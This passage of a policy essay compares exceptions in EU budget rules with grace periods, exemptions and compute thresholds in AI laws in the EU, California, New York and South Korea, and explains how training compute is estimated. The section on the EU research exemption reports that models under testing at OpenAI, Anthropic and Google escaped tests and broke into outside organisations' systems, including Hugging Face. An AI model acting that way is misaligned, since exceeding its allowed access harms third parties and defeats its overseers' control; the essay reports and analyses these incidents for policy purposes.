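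Finance ministries have a stronger motive. Schmidt and Sigwalt (2022), in *Fiscal policy orientation in the euro area in real-time*, compared the budget plans of 11 euro countries between 1999 and 2019 with the outcomes. On average, governments planned to tighten when the economy was weak, but actual policy showed no clear link with the economy. Schmidt and Sigwalt suggest that governments may announce stricter budgets than they carry out, although pressure from lenders could also explain the plans. A government's favourable estimate doesn't prove it is cheating. Italy's estimate for 2018 was much more favourable than the Commission's, but the OECD's figures were almost the same as Italy's.

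Pressure to change the method is harder to detect, and none of these studies measures it. The governments subject to the limit have an opportunity to exert it, because their experts debate the EU's method for measuring compliance and their finance ministers have to endorse it. Darvas attributes some of the revisions for Latvia and France to changes in method, but most of them to unexpected changes in the economy. Kempkes found that a change the Commission made to its method in 2004 didn't explain the bias. The best safeguard is probably to publish old and new figures side by side for several past years before a new method takes effect, so that everyone can see which governments would benefit.

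To address bias in the estimates themselves, Kempkes proposes a control account. The government would record the cyclical adjustment it used in each budget. After eight to ten years, roughly one business cycle, an official would check whether the adjustments had averaged zero. If they had allowed excess borrowing of 4% of GDP, the government would have to borrow that much less over the next cycle. Past budgets would not be reopened, and governments would gain less from optimistic estimates because extra borrowing now would lower later limits. However, a minister who expects to leave office within four years may not care about those later limits.

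### The EU's switch to net expenditure

By 2019, experts at several institutions, including the Commission, the IMF and Bruegel, had suggested replacing the EU's many indicators with a debt target and a limit on spending growth. The EU moved in this direction in its 2024 reform. Instead of a yearly improvement in the structural balance, governments now follow a path for net expenditure, which is meant to reduce debt as a share of GDP. According to Carnazza and Tomasone, net expenditure is government spending minus:

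- interest payments
- the effect of new tax measures
- the part of unemployment benefits that is due to the business cycle
- one-off and other temporary items

A government can spend €5 billion more a year and stay on its path if it raises taxes by that amount, but not if the extra revenue comes from a boom. The official checking compliance no longer needs to estimate how much of total tax revenue came from the boom, which was a large part of the old problem.

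Carnazza and Tomasone think this changes little. The new indicator's definition doesn't include the output gap or the NAWRU, but separating cyclical unemployment benefits from the rest still requires an assumption about normal unemployment. They expect the old bias to continue and describe the new indicator as very close to the structural balance.

They are right that net expenditure still has to be partly estimated, but they probably overstate how much this matters for yearly compliance. If the budget balance has a sensitivity of 0.5 to the output gap, an error of two points in the gap changes the estimated structural balance by 1% of GDP. By contrast, if a country spends 1.5% of GDP on unemployment benefits and economists wrongly classify a fifth of this as cyclical, the error in net expenditure is only 0.3% of GDP. Estimates of the revenue from new tax measures may be a bigger problem.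 If a finance ministry claims that a tax reform will raise €12 billion and it raises €8 billion, the government can spend €4 billion too much until someone corrects the figure. Governments can also still try to classify ordinary spending as one-off.

The larger uncertainty is now in setting the path, which requires a forecast of GDP growth because the aim is to reduce debt relative to GDP. If spending starts at 45% of GDP and is allowed to grow by 3% a year, and GDP is forecast to grow by 3.5%, spending should fall to about 44.1% of GDP after four years. If GDP grows by only 3% a year, spending stays at 45%. With revenue at a constant share of GDP, the deficit is then almost 0.9% of GDP larger than planned, even though the government has followed its path exactly. Compliance is easier to judge, but a forecasting error now leads to extra debt instead of a breach.

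## Exceptions and grace periods in AI laws

AI laws mostly make exceptions for particular models and companies, or for a period after the law starts, whereas budget rules mostly make them for bad times. Clauses that suspend a duty during an emergency are rare in AI laws, but the EU's AI Act has one for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 46 of the Act as adopted in 2024, a national authority can let a company sell such a system before it has passed the required checks, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The permission lasts only while the company completes the checks. In urgent cases the police can start using a system without permission, but they must apply for it without undue delay. If the authority refuses, they have to stop using the system and discard the results. The Act has no such clause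 for general-purpose models, the broadly capable models to which the compute threshold applies.

### Contesting the EU's compute threshold

A developer can instead try to rebut the presumption that a model above 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models. The presumption obliges the developer to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) don't bind developers, but they explain how the Commission intends to apply the Act:

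1. Before the main training run, the developer estimates how much compute the model will use in total.
2. If the estimate is over the threshold, the developer notifies the Commission within two weeks and explains how it calculated the figure. If the estimate is under, the developer keeps track of its compute and notifies the Commission once it knows that the model will cross.
3. With the notification, the developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk.
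4. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments and gives reasons. Before a rejection, it sends the developer a draft and hears its response.

The developer bears the burden of proof. Its most promising argument is that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It can support this with test results, or with forecast results if training hasn't finished. The Commission then decides whether the evidence clearly calls the presumption into question, based partly on how far the model is over the threshold.

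The most advanced models keep improving, while the threshold has stayed at 10²⁵ operations. At 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations, the successor to Apertus would probably be well behind the best models of 2026, so its developer could make a good case for an exception. More and more models just above the threshold will be in this position. If the Commission routinely accepts their developers' arguments, the exception will have much the same effect as a higher threshold. But the wording of the law suggests that exceptions should be rare. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the text as of July 2026, a developer must show that its model is harmless "exceptionally" and because of its "specific characteristics". It isn't obvious that being a year or two behind the leaders is a specific characteristic.

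Safeguards don't count as a reason for an exception. If a model could help someone build a weapon but refuses such requests, the Commission still treats it as posing systemic risk, and the refusals count towards the developer's duty to reduce that risk. This rule is sensible because a developer could weaken its safeguards after getting the exception, and because officials can classify the model without first judging how well the safeguards work.

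Applying for an exemption doesn't suspend any duties. Suppose the developer of the Apertus successor notifies the Commission in March and the model crosses the threshold in June, about 95% of the way through training. If the Commission accepts the developer's arguments in September, the developer has to meet the extra duties only from June to September. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties continue. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, but the extra duties still protect the public while the Commission decides.

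In Halac and Yared's model, the rule-setter deters false claims by punishing applicants caught by a check. The AI Act relies mainly on weak applications gaining the developer no time. That deters stalling, but a developer with a doubtful case has little to lose by trying, and each attempt takes up officials' time. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They can probably assess a few applications a year thoroughly, but they would struggle if dozens of companies crossed the threshold and most applied.

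Forecasts made before training, like a finance ministry's growth forecasts, come from a party that benefits from a favourable result. The guidelines partly correct for this by requiring a developer whose arguments the Commission has accepted to notify it again if the facts change substantially, or if the developer learns that the original information was seriously incomplete, wrong or misleading. The Commission can then withdraw the exception. If the developer of the Apertus successor forecast weak programming skills and later tests showed strong ones, it would have to notify the Commission again. But the exception has no end date, so nobody has to review it unless the developer reports a change or the Commission notices one.

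Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the Commission had accepted a rebuttal. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protections, but not to publish rebuttals or its reasons for accepting them. If a large model is missing from the list, the Commission may have excused it, its developer may have failed to notify, or its compute may be below the threshold. A lack of publicly known cases therefore wouldn't show that nobody has used the exception.

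### Models below the threshold

The Commission can also extend the duties to a model that used less compute if the model's abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can designate such a model on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission has to show that the model qualifies, and the duties begin only when it informs the developer of its decision. If a developer crosses the threshold without notifying the Commission, the Commission can designate the model and fine the developer, and the duties count from the moment of crossing.

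Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, the developer of a model designated for its abilities or impact can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision. The request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since then, and if it fails, the developer can try again after another six months. This suits a field in which an exceptional model may become ordinary within a year. The article doesn't provide the same review for a developer whose rebuttal failed, although its model may fall behind just as quickly. Legislators could easily have set a fixed date for a new review for both kinds of developer.

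### The year without fines

Under the Commission's guidelines, developers of general-purpose models had to comply from 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine them. Those already training a model above the threshold had until 16 August 2025 to notify the Commission. The Commission could rule on rebuttals and designate models from the first day, but for the first year it could not punish developers that ignored it.

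The guidelines say that from 2 August 2026 the Commission will use fines against developers that aren't fully compliant on that date. Under this wording, a company that ignored its duties for eleven months and caught up in July 2026 would probably escape a fine. It would have saved nearly a year of compliance costs compared with a company that obeyed from the start.

In the guidelines, the Commission also promises leniency that the Act doesn't define. Developers that expected difficulties could tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, how and when they would comply. The Commission said it would give particular consideration to companies releasing their first model with systemic risk. Microsoft had asked for extra time for companies that signed the code of practice. The guidelines gave them no fixed extension, but case-by-case leniency can have a similar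 effect. Officials can tailor it to a struggling company more easily than a fixed extension, but they grant it without published criteria or an end date, so companies can't tell whether a competitor is getting more time.

Models released before August 2025 keep their later deadline of 2 August 2027 for their whole life. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run and includes everything the developer later does to improve it. If a company released a model in June 2025 and gave it a large amount of reasoning training in 2026, the improved version would apparently keep the longer deadline, whereas a model from a new main run begun in 2026 would not get it. The guidelines therefore favor developers who extend old models, though competition probably limits this advantage because a leading developer can't rely on a base model from early 2025 for long.

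Developers of older models also don't have to retrain them if retraining is impossible, or if information about the training data no longer exists or would be disproportionately difficult to retrieve. They must disclose and justify each such gap in their copyright policy and their public summary of the training data. This exception is therefore more transparent than a successful rebuttal, although it matters much less.

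### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The EU AI Act's main requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and a year later to AI built into regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days before the first of these dates and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Whether these requirements apply depends on a system's purpose, regardless of compute, but the delay is the EU's clearest example so far of extending a grace period in AI law.

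The main argument for delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without a standard, it has to decide for itself what the Act means by adequate risk management, for example, and may find out years later that the authorities disagree. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Several countries had also been slow to set up the authorities and testing arrangements that companies would need. A small software company that wanted to comply in August 2026 could have struggled to find out how.

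Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the delay from the position that the Act demands too much. She argues that most of the changes are cosmetic and that Brussels has only given itself more time. If the requirements are excessive, companies will face the same problem in December 2027. People who think the requirements are necessary object that job applicants and borrowers will go another 16 months without the Act's protection. The delay also rewards companies that did nothing and gives them a reason to expect another extension.

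The 16-month delay also gives companies 16 more months to release high-risk systems under an exemption with no end date, and this less obvious drawback may be the larger one. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the Omnibus, a company that has lawfully sold a single unit before the deadline can go on selling the same model without extra requirements as long as the design stays the same. For example, a company that launches a tool for ranking job applicants in November 2027 and never changes it significantly could still sell it to private employers in 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original date, the same tool would have had to comply from its launch. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

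Frequent updates will limit the damage, because most software changes a lot within a few years. But companies will have a reason to call their updates minor, and someone will have to decide which ones are significant. A compliance deadline for older systems would have been simpler. The Act sets one for general-purpose models, and the Omnibus sets one for providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text. These providers had to start marking the output as artificial by 2 December 2026 if the system was on the market before August.

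The Commission had proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the readiness of the standards. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. Fixed dates let companies plan and prevent anyone from postponing the duties by working slowly on a standard. However, the standards may not be ready by December 2027, in which case legislators will hear the same argument for delay.

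EU lawmakers didn't consistently apply the argument that missing standards justified a delay. By October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested standards for general-purpose models, yet the Omnibus left the deadlines for those models unchanged. Their developers can follow the code of practice, which the Commission presents as a comparable tool for showing compliance, although it doesn't create the same legal presumption as standards do. The standards bodies' failure to deliver was a good reason to give companies more help, but the treatment of general-purpose models suggests that an interim code might have provided some of that help without a 16-month delay.

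### Does the EU's research exemption cover testing?

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, as quoted by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release or first use. The preamble in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* likewise excludes models that developers use only for research, development and prototyping before release. The exemption is meant to let people experiment without first doing the paperwork for a product. It attracted little public attention until models that companies were testing broke into other organisations' computers.

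In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the hack. An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations, and Google reported in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it was unclear whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape from testing. Lawyers cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) argue that the exemption puts such testing outside the Act.

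The Commission, however, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. The Act also requires a developer to notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the threshold, which is usually before training starts. That requirement would make little sense if the Act did not apply to a model until its release.

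The opposing argument rests on the Act being product legislation, built around placing things on the market, as Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. The Commission's guidelines are also less clear than its statement to Soares. They require risk assessment from the start of the main training run, but classify a model as posing systemic risk only once it meets the legal condition. The Apertus successor might not meet it until 95% of its training is done.

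The Commission's reading seems stronger for a model that the developer intends to release than for one it never means to release. If a release is planned, training and testing are steps towards putting a product on the market, and the duty to notify clearly applies before the release. Apollo Research reads Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, including deployment inside the company, so a company that deploys a model for its own staff would no longer be exempt. However, Apollo Research also points out a gap in the wording. The provision on who falls under the Act mentions placing a general-purpose model on the market but not putting one into service, so a company could argue that purely internal use doesn't count. Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

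The wording matters more than usual here because the developer controls when the exemption ends. It doesn't have to apply for the exemption, give reasons or tell anyone, and it can prolong the exemption by postponing the release. An accident during testing may also happen before anyone decides whether to release the model. If the duties depended on that decision, a developer could scrap the model after an accident and argue that the Act had never applied to it. Legislators could avoid this by keeping the exemption for small experiments but ending it once a model crosses the compute threshold or gains access to the internet.

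The year without fines may cause the Commission as much trouble as the research exemption. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July 2026, shortly before the Commission could impose fines. Soares also reports that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public collection of software packages. The duties already applied in both months, but the guidelines tie fines to compliance from August onwards. The Commission will therefore probably have a stronger case if it can show that poor security or missing reports continued after 2 August.

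So far the Commission has mostly asked for information. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's account of the Euronews report. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that it was still assessing the replies in early December 2026 and that formal investigations could open that month. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, thinks the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. A court ruling would settle more than further guidelines, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with binding force.

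### American state laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. Its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. Developers above the threshold have fewer duties if their revenue is lower, but they can't gain an exemption by arguing that their models are harmless. All of them must publish a report when they release a new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Only those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a detailed safety framework.

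Revenue is easy to verify because companies already keep accounts that auditors check, but it is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with $3 billion from investors and $50 million in sales could train one of the world's most capable models and still face only the lighter duties. Using the previous year's revenue also creates a short grace period. If a company's revenue first passes $500 million in March 2027, the full duties begin in January 2028. This delay is reasonable because revenue isn't certain until the year is over. It also ends automatically, unlike the EU's exemption for older high-risk systems.

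SB 53 avoids much of the European dispute about testing. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold, and large developers must regularly send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full version for five years. An investigator can therefore check later whether the redactions were justified.

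New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, and it exempted accredited universities doing academic research. Before signing it that December, the governor agreed with the legislature to bring it closer to California's law, partly by adopting the $500 million revenue condition. Its deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, much shorter than California's. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It requires yearly independent audits of large developers, but only from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An extra year is easier to justify for audits than for incident reports, because few firms have experience auditing frontier models, while a company needs little preparation to report an incident.

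### South Korea's grace period for fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its implementing decree sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for the duties to assess and reduce risks over a model's lifetime. The duties applied from the start, but the science ministry announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year. The EU also introduced duties before penalties.

The words "at least" make the Korean grace period less definite than the European one. Companies in the EU knew that fines would become possible on 2 August 2026, whereas the Korean announcement gave only the earliest date, 22 January 2027, and the ministry could extend the period without asking parliament. The difference probably matters little to the largest developers, because Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a tiny sum for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars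 on training. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover.

### How the exceptions compare

| Provision | Trigger | Exception | Who decides | Time limit | Publication | Duty after it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: rebuttal | More than 10²⁵ operations | No systemic-risk duties | Commission | None | List of models with systemic risk, but not of excused ones | Full duties if the Commission withdraws the exception |
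| EU: older general-purpose models | Release before 2 August 2025 | More time to comply | Automatic | 2 August 2027 | Gaps in training-data information | Full compliance |
| EU: older high-risk systems | On the market before the duties start | No high-risk duties while the design stays the same | Automatic | None, or 2 August 2030 for public authorities | None | Full compliance after a significant design change |
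| EU: research exemption | Work before release or first use | The Act doesn't apply, though the scope is disputed | Developer, at first | Until release or first use | None | Full duties |
| California: smaller developers | More than 10²⁶ operations, revenue up to $500 million | No safety framework | Automatic | Until the year after revenue passes $500 million | Reports on new models | Publish and follow a framework |
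| South Korea: fines | Duties under the AI Basic Act | No fines | Science ministry | At least one year | General announcement | Fines become possible |

Only the EU's rebuttal requires an official to examine a developer's reasons. Most of the other exceptions depend on a date, a revenue figure or the developer's own view of its activities. Regulators therefore have little to verify, but they also learn little from the exceptions. A regulator that had to approve each extension would know which companies were behind and why. The EU could get much of that information without an approval procedure by requiring companies to register when they rely on a grace period or the research exemption. Short entries giving each model's name, the provision and the expected end date would be enough to show how many powerful models are outside the rules.

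## Measuring training compute and revising the threshold

A developer's training compute is an estimate, though the rules in the last section mostly treat it as a known figure. Developers can calculate it in two ways, which sometimes give quite different answers. Developers and regulators can also disagree about which operations belong in the total. Even with a perfect count, a fixed threshold would cover a different part of the industry each year, because the largest models keep growing while the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling.

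### Two ways to estimate training compute

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they actually reached. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters released in 2024, on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Each has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If all of them had run for 70 days, or 6.05 million seconds, at 40% utilisation, the total would be:

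16,384 × 6.05 × 10⁶ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations

Utilisation is the hardest of these numbers to predict. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that it is usually between 20% and 60% for language models. At 35%, the example above would come to 3.4 × 10²⁵, and at 45% to 4.4 × 10²⁵. The developer also needs the peak speed for the number format it used. Chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so using the 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run would halve the estimate.

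The parameter method starts from the model and its data. For every token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. That makes six in total:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Meta used about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵. The formula leaves out most of the work of attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in the same text. That work grows with the length of the text. Most of Llama's training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, but about 5% used texts of 131,000. A detailed calculation that allows for this gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 7% more. Llama is roughly four times over the EU threshold either way. But the same percentage correction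 would push a model over the threshold if the simple formula put it at 0.97 × 10²⁵.

The word "active" matters for models called mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The correct total is 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the EU threshold. Someone who counted every parameter would get 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is over both the EU and California thresholds.

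Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Earlier research they cite found differences of up to a factor of 2. They therefore proposed that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If the hardware method gave 1.2 × 10²⁵ and the parameter method 0.86 × 10²⁵, the geometric mean would be just over 10²⁵.

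The European Commission's (2025) guidelines are looser. A developer may use any method if, in its best judgement, the true total is within 30% of the figure it reports, and it must document its assumptions. With that margin, the true total could be on either side of the threshold whenever the developer reports between about 0.77 and 1.43 × 10²⁵. Some margin is unavoidable, especially for estimates made before training. But the developer in the last example has an obvious reason to report 0.86 × 10²⁵, and the guidelines don't require it to mention the other figure. EU governments learned to treat a similar margin in the budget rules as extra room.

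Regulators could limit this by asking for both estimates when a model is close to the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. That seems far too lenient, since honest estimates rarely differ by more than a factor of two. A factor of three would already justify some questions. They also suggest checking the figures against cloud companies' records of how many chips a customer rented and for how long. But about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so this check would often need foreign cooperation, and it wouldn't be independent where developers own the data centres they use.

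Errors in forecasting the run itself probably matter less. Developers choose the chips, the data and the training plan shortly before the main run, when they commit most of the money. Chips failed about every three hours while Meta was training Llama 3, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the failures lowered utilisation by only about 1%.

### Which operations count

The EU AI Act counts the cumulative compute behind a model, including activities that improve its abilities before release. Under the guidelines of the European Commission, a developer should as a general rule include all compute that contributed to those abilities, and every operation counts equally whatever the number format. The guidelines leave out:

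- testing that doesn't improve the model
- failed experiments, and research that helped only because people learned from it
- training a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from
- training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers

Synthetic data was one of the most disputed items. Microsoft had asked the EU to exclude it. Erben and colleagues also argued against counting it in most cases, because developers can reuse it for other models and it is hard to audit, though they acknowledged that the Act's preamble mentions it. The Commission mostly included it. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text.

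This exception gives developers a way to get under the threshold. If the developer of the Apertus successor published its synthetic data, the model's total would fall from 1.05 × 10²⁵ to 0.97 × 10²⁵. Publishing the data might help other researchers, but it wouldn't make the model less capable.

Generating data can take far more compute than learning from it. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, learned by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to choose each move and 10¹¹ to train on it. A rule that counted only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the total. In reasoning training, the model similarly makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the results, so counting only the compute used to update the parameters would be a serious mistake.

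The exclusion of parent models is harder to defend. Suppose a company spends 10²⁶ operations training a model with 400 billion active parameters and uses it to write 2 trillion tokens of training text. Writing the text takes about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and training a model with 30 billion parameters on that text takes another 0.4 × 10²⁴. With the parent's training excluded, the smaller model's total is 2 × 10²⁴, a fifth of the EU threshold, although it may have learned much of what the parent could do. The Commission can still designate such a model individually, but only if it knows about the model. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

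One practical argument for the exclusion is that a company that buys text from another developer's model often can't know how much compute went into that model, and nobody knows how to divide the original model's compute among the models that learn from it. Erben and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with combined models. If a developer merges ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ operations, into a mixture of experts, they recommend counting only the largest, since combining models rarely creates new abilities. They admit that a developer could use this to hide compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer adds up the compute behind all the combined parameters, which gives 10²⁶ operations. This probably overstates the abilities of some merged models, but it is easier to apply and harder to exploit.

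Companies often modify a model that somebody else trained. The law firm Slaughter and May's summary, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, explains that a company that does this takes on the duties of a model provider only if it changes the model significantly. The main sign of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than the threshold for a new model.

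The one-third threshold leaves a lot of room for modification. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used an estimated 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the later training that taught it to reason. This is a quarter of the compute it used for the original training, so another company could have made the same modification without reaching a third. Three companies in succession could also each add 30% to the compute of the version they received. The model would then have more than twice its original compute, but none of them would have reached the threshold if each treated the version it received as the original. The rule's advantage is that it leaves alone the thousands of small companies that adapt a model for their own use. California's SB 53 instead adds the compute for later modifications to that of the original run.

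None of these totals includes inference, the compute a model uses to answer people's questions. *Beyond Training* gives the example of a developer who can get the same ability from either 10²⁶ operations of training or 10²⁴ and much more computing per answer. Erben and colleagues leave inference out because it happens after release and often under someone else's control. A developer can't know before training how long its customers will run the model on each question. That is a good reason to leave inference out of this total, but it also makes a low total a weaker guide to what the model can do in use.

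### How a fixed threshold drifts

For most models, measurement errors matter less than the growth of training compute over time. The compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says it doubles about every six months, or grows fourfold a year. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the average difference between the two estimation methods equals less than three months of growth.

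At the same time, better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for any given ability. *The Closing Window* cited estimates of 3-fold to 60-fold a year, so this rate is much less certain. The table shows how quickly each trend moves by a factor of ten:

| Trend | Yearly change | Time for a tenfold change |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the largest runs | 4 times larger | 20 months |
| Size of the largest runs | 4.5 times larger | 18 months |
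| Size of the largest runs | 5 times larger | 17 months |
| Compute for a given ability | 3 times smaller | 25 months |
| Compute for a given ability | 60 times smaller | 7 months |

If a threshold starts at a tenth of the largest run and that run's compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the threshold is only a hundredth of the largest run after about 18 months. It then covers many models that are well behind the leaders. Meanwhile, at the slower rate of improvement, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations when the law passed takes only 10²⁵ about two years later. After that, models can have the ability without crossing a threshold of 10²⁵.

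The two trends call for revisions in opposite directions, so whether a threshold is outdated, and in which direction, depends on its purpose. Suppose a legislature chose 10²⁵ because that was the size of the largest models, and three years have passed. To keep covering only the largest models, it would have to raise the threshold to about 9 × 10²⁶. To cover every model with the abilities that worried it at the time, it would have to lower the threshold to about 4 × 10²³, even with the slower rate of improvement. The two figures differ by a factor of more than two thousand.

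The growth figures cover the years up to 2024, and the spread of reasoning training may have changed the growth rate since then. A threshold in dollars would also fall behind the largest training runs, though a little more slowly. The price of an operation falls by a factor of about 1.35 each year, so a fixed sum buys more compute, but the compute used in the largest runs grows much faster than that.

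Forecasts of how many models would cross 10²⁵ were extremely uncertain. Erben and colleagues made projections for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their ranges ran from 25 to 2,007 models overall. Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 by June 2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months. For 10²⁶, Epoch AI projected in 2025 about ten models by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. If that is roughly right, moving the EU threshold to 10²⁶ would relieve the regulator for only a few years.

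### The case for 10²⁶

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶. They think a compute threshold works best for finding the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10²⁵ captures too many, including older ones that probably don't pose systemic risks. Regulators have limited staff. If a thorough evaluation took six people six months, the 36-person evaluation unit that Stan described could complete 12 a year.

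They also give two general reasons to raise a threshold. Society may adapt to a capability, for instance when defenders use AI to find security flaws before attackers do. A low threshold may also keep smaller developers and research institutions out of the market. The main reason to lower a threshold is more efficient training, but they would do so only as a last resort because a lower threshold could also capture many older models. They suggest that if lowering it became necessary, the law might also need a condition based on when a developer trained the model.

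The case for raising the threshold to 10²⁶ relies on the Commission's power to designate smaller models with dangerous abilities that fall below it. The case is much weaker if that power doesn't work well in practice. Raising the threshold would save the Commission some evaluations, but it would also shift the burden of proof to the Commission for models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Developers would stop reporting these models, even though the Commission would need to know which ones to examine.

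They acknowledge that neither number would work if companies stopped building larger models and instead kept improving old ones with additional training that used little compute. Abilities would then rise while total compute barely changed, and a threshold low enough to catch the improved models would catch almost everything else too. In early 2025 they saw no sign of this, but they said they would have given different advice a year earlier.

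### Three ways to update a threshold

A regulator could set the threshold at a fraction of the largest known training run, such as a tenth. The threshold would then keep up with the industry without a new decision each time. Erben and colleagues warn that the leading companies could influence it through what they disclose. If the largest known run is 5 × 10²⁶, the threshold is 5 × 10²⁵, and a company's second-best model at 8 × 10²⁵ is covered. The company could exempt that model by announcing a run of 10²⁷, which would raise the threshold to 10²⁶. Keeping the run secret would leave the threshold low, which might suit a company whose smaller competitors find compliance expensive. Using the trend across many large models would reduce the influence of any single announcement. But such a formula doesn't account for efficiency, so the threshold would rise even if smaller models were becoming more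 dangerous.

Under scheduled reviews, the regulator reconsiders the threshold at fixed intervals and consults companies and experts. Everyone knows when the threshold may change, so companies can try to exploit the timing. A developer that expects a higher threshold in July could delay a June release by a few weeks, or publish reassuring test results just before the consultation. The compute used in the largest training runs also doubles roughly every six months, so the regulator has to allow for growth until the next review.

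With continuous assessment, a permanent expert body follows the field and can recommend a change at any time. This allows the fastest response to a sudden breakthrough, and the staff build up knowledge between decisions. But it needs the most staff and makes planning harder for developers. Companies could also try to influence the timing of changes by revealing abilities they do not intend to release.

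Erben and colleagues lean towards combining continuous assessment with formal reviews twice a year. They suggest publishing non-binding forecasts of future thresholds, so that a company starting a training run of two to six months knows roughly what to expect, and perhaps setting a minimum time between changes, except in emergencies. The fixed reviews seem more important than the continuous assessment, because a body that can act at any time can also put off an awkward decision indefinitely, as the EU's experience suggests.

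### Who can change the number

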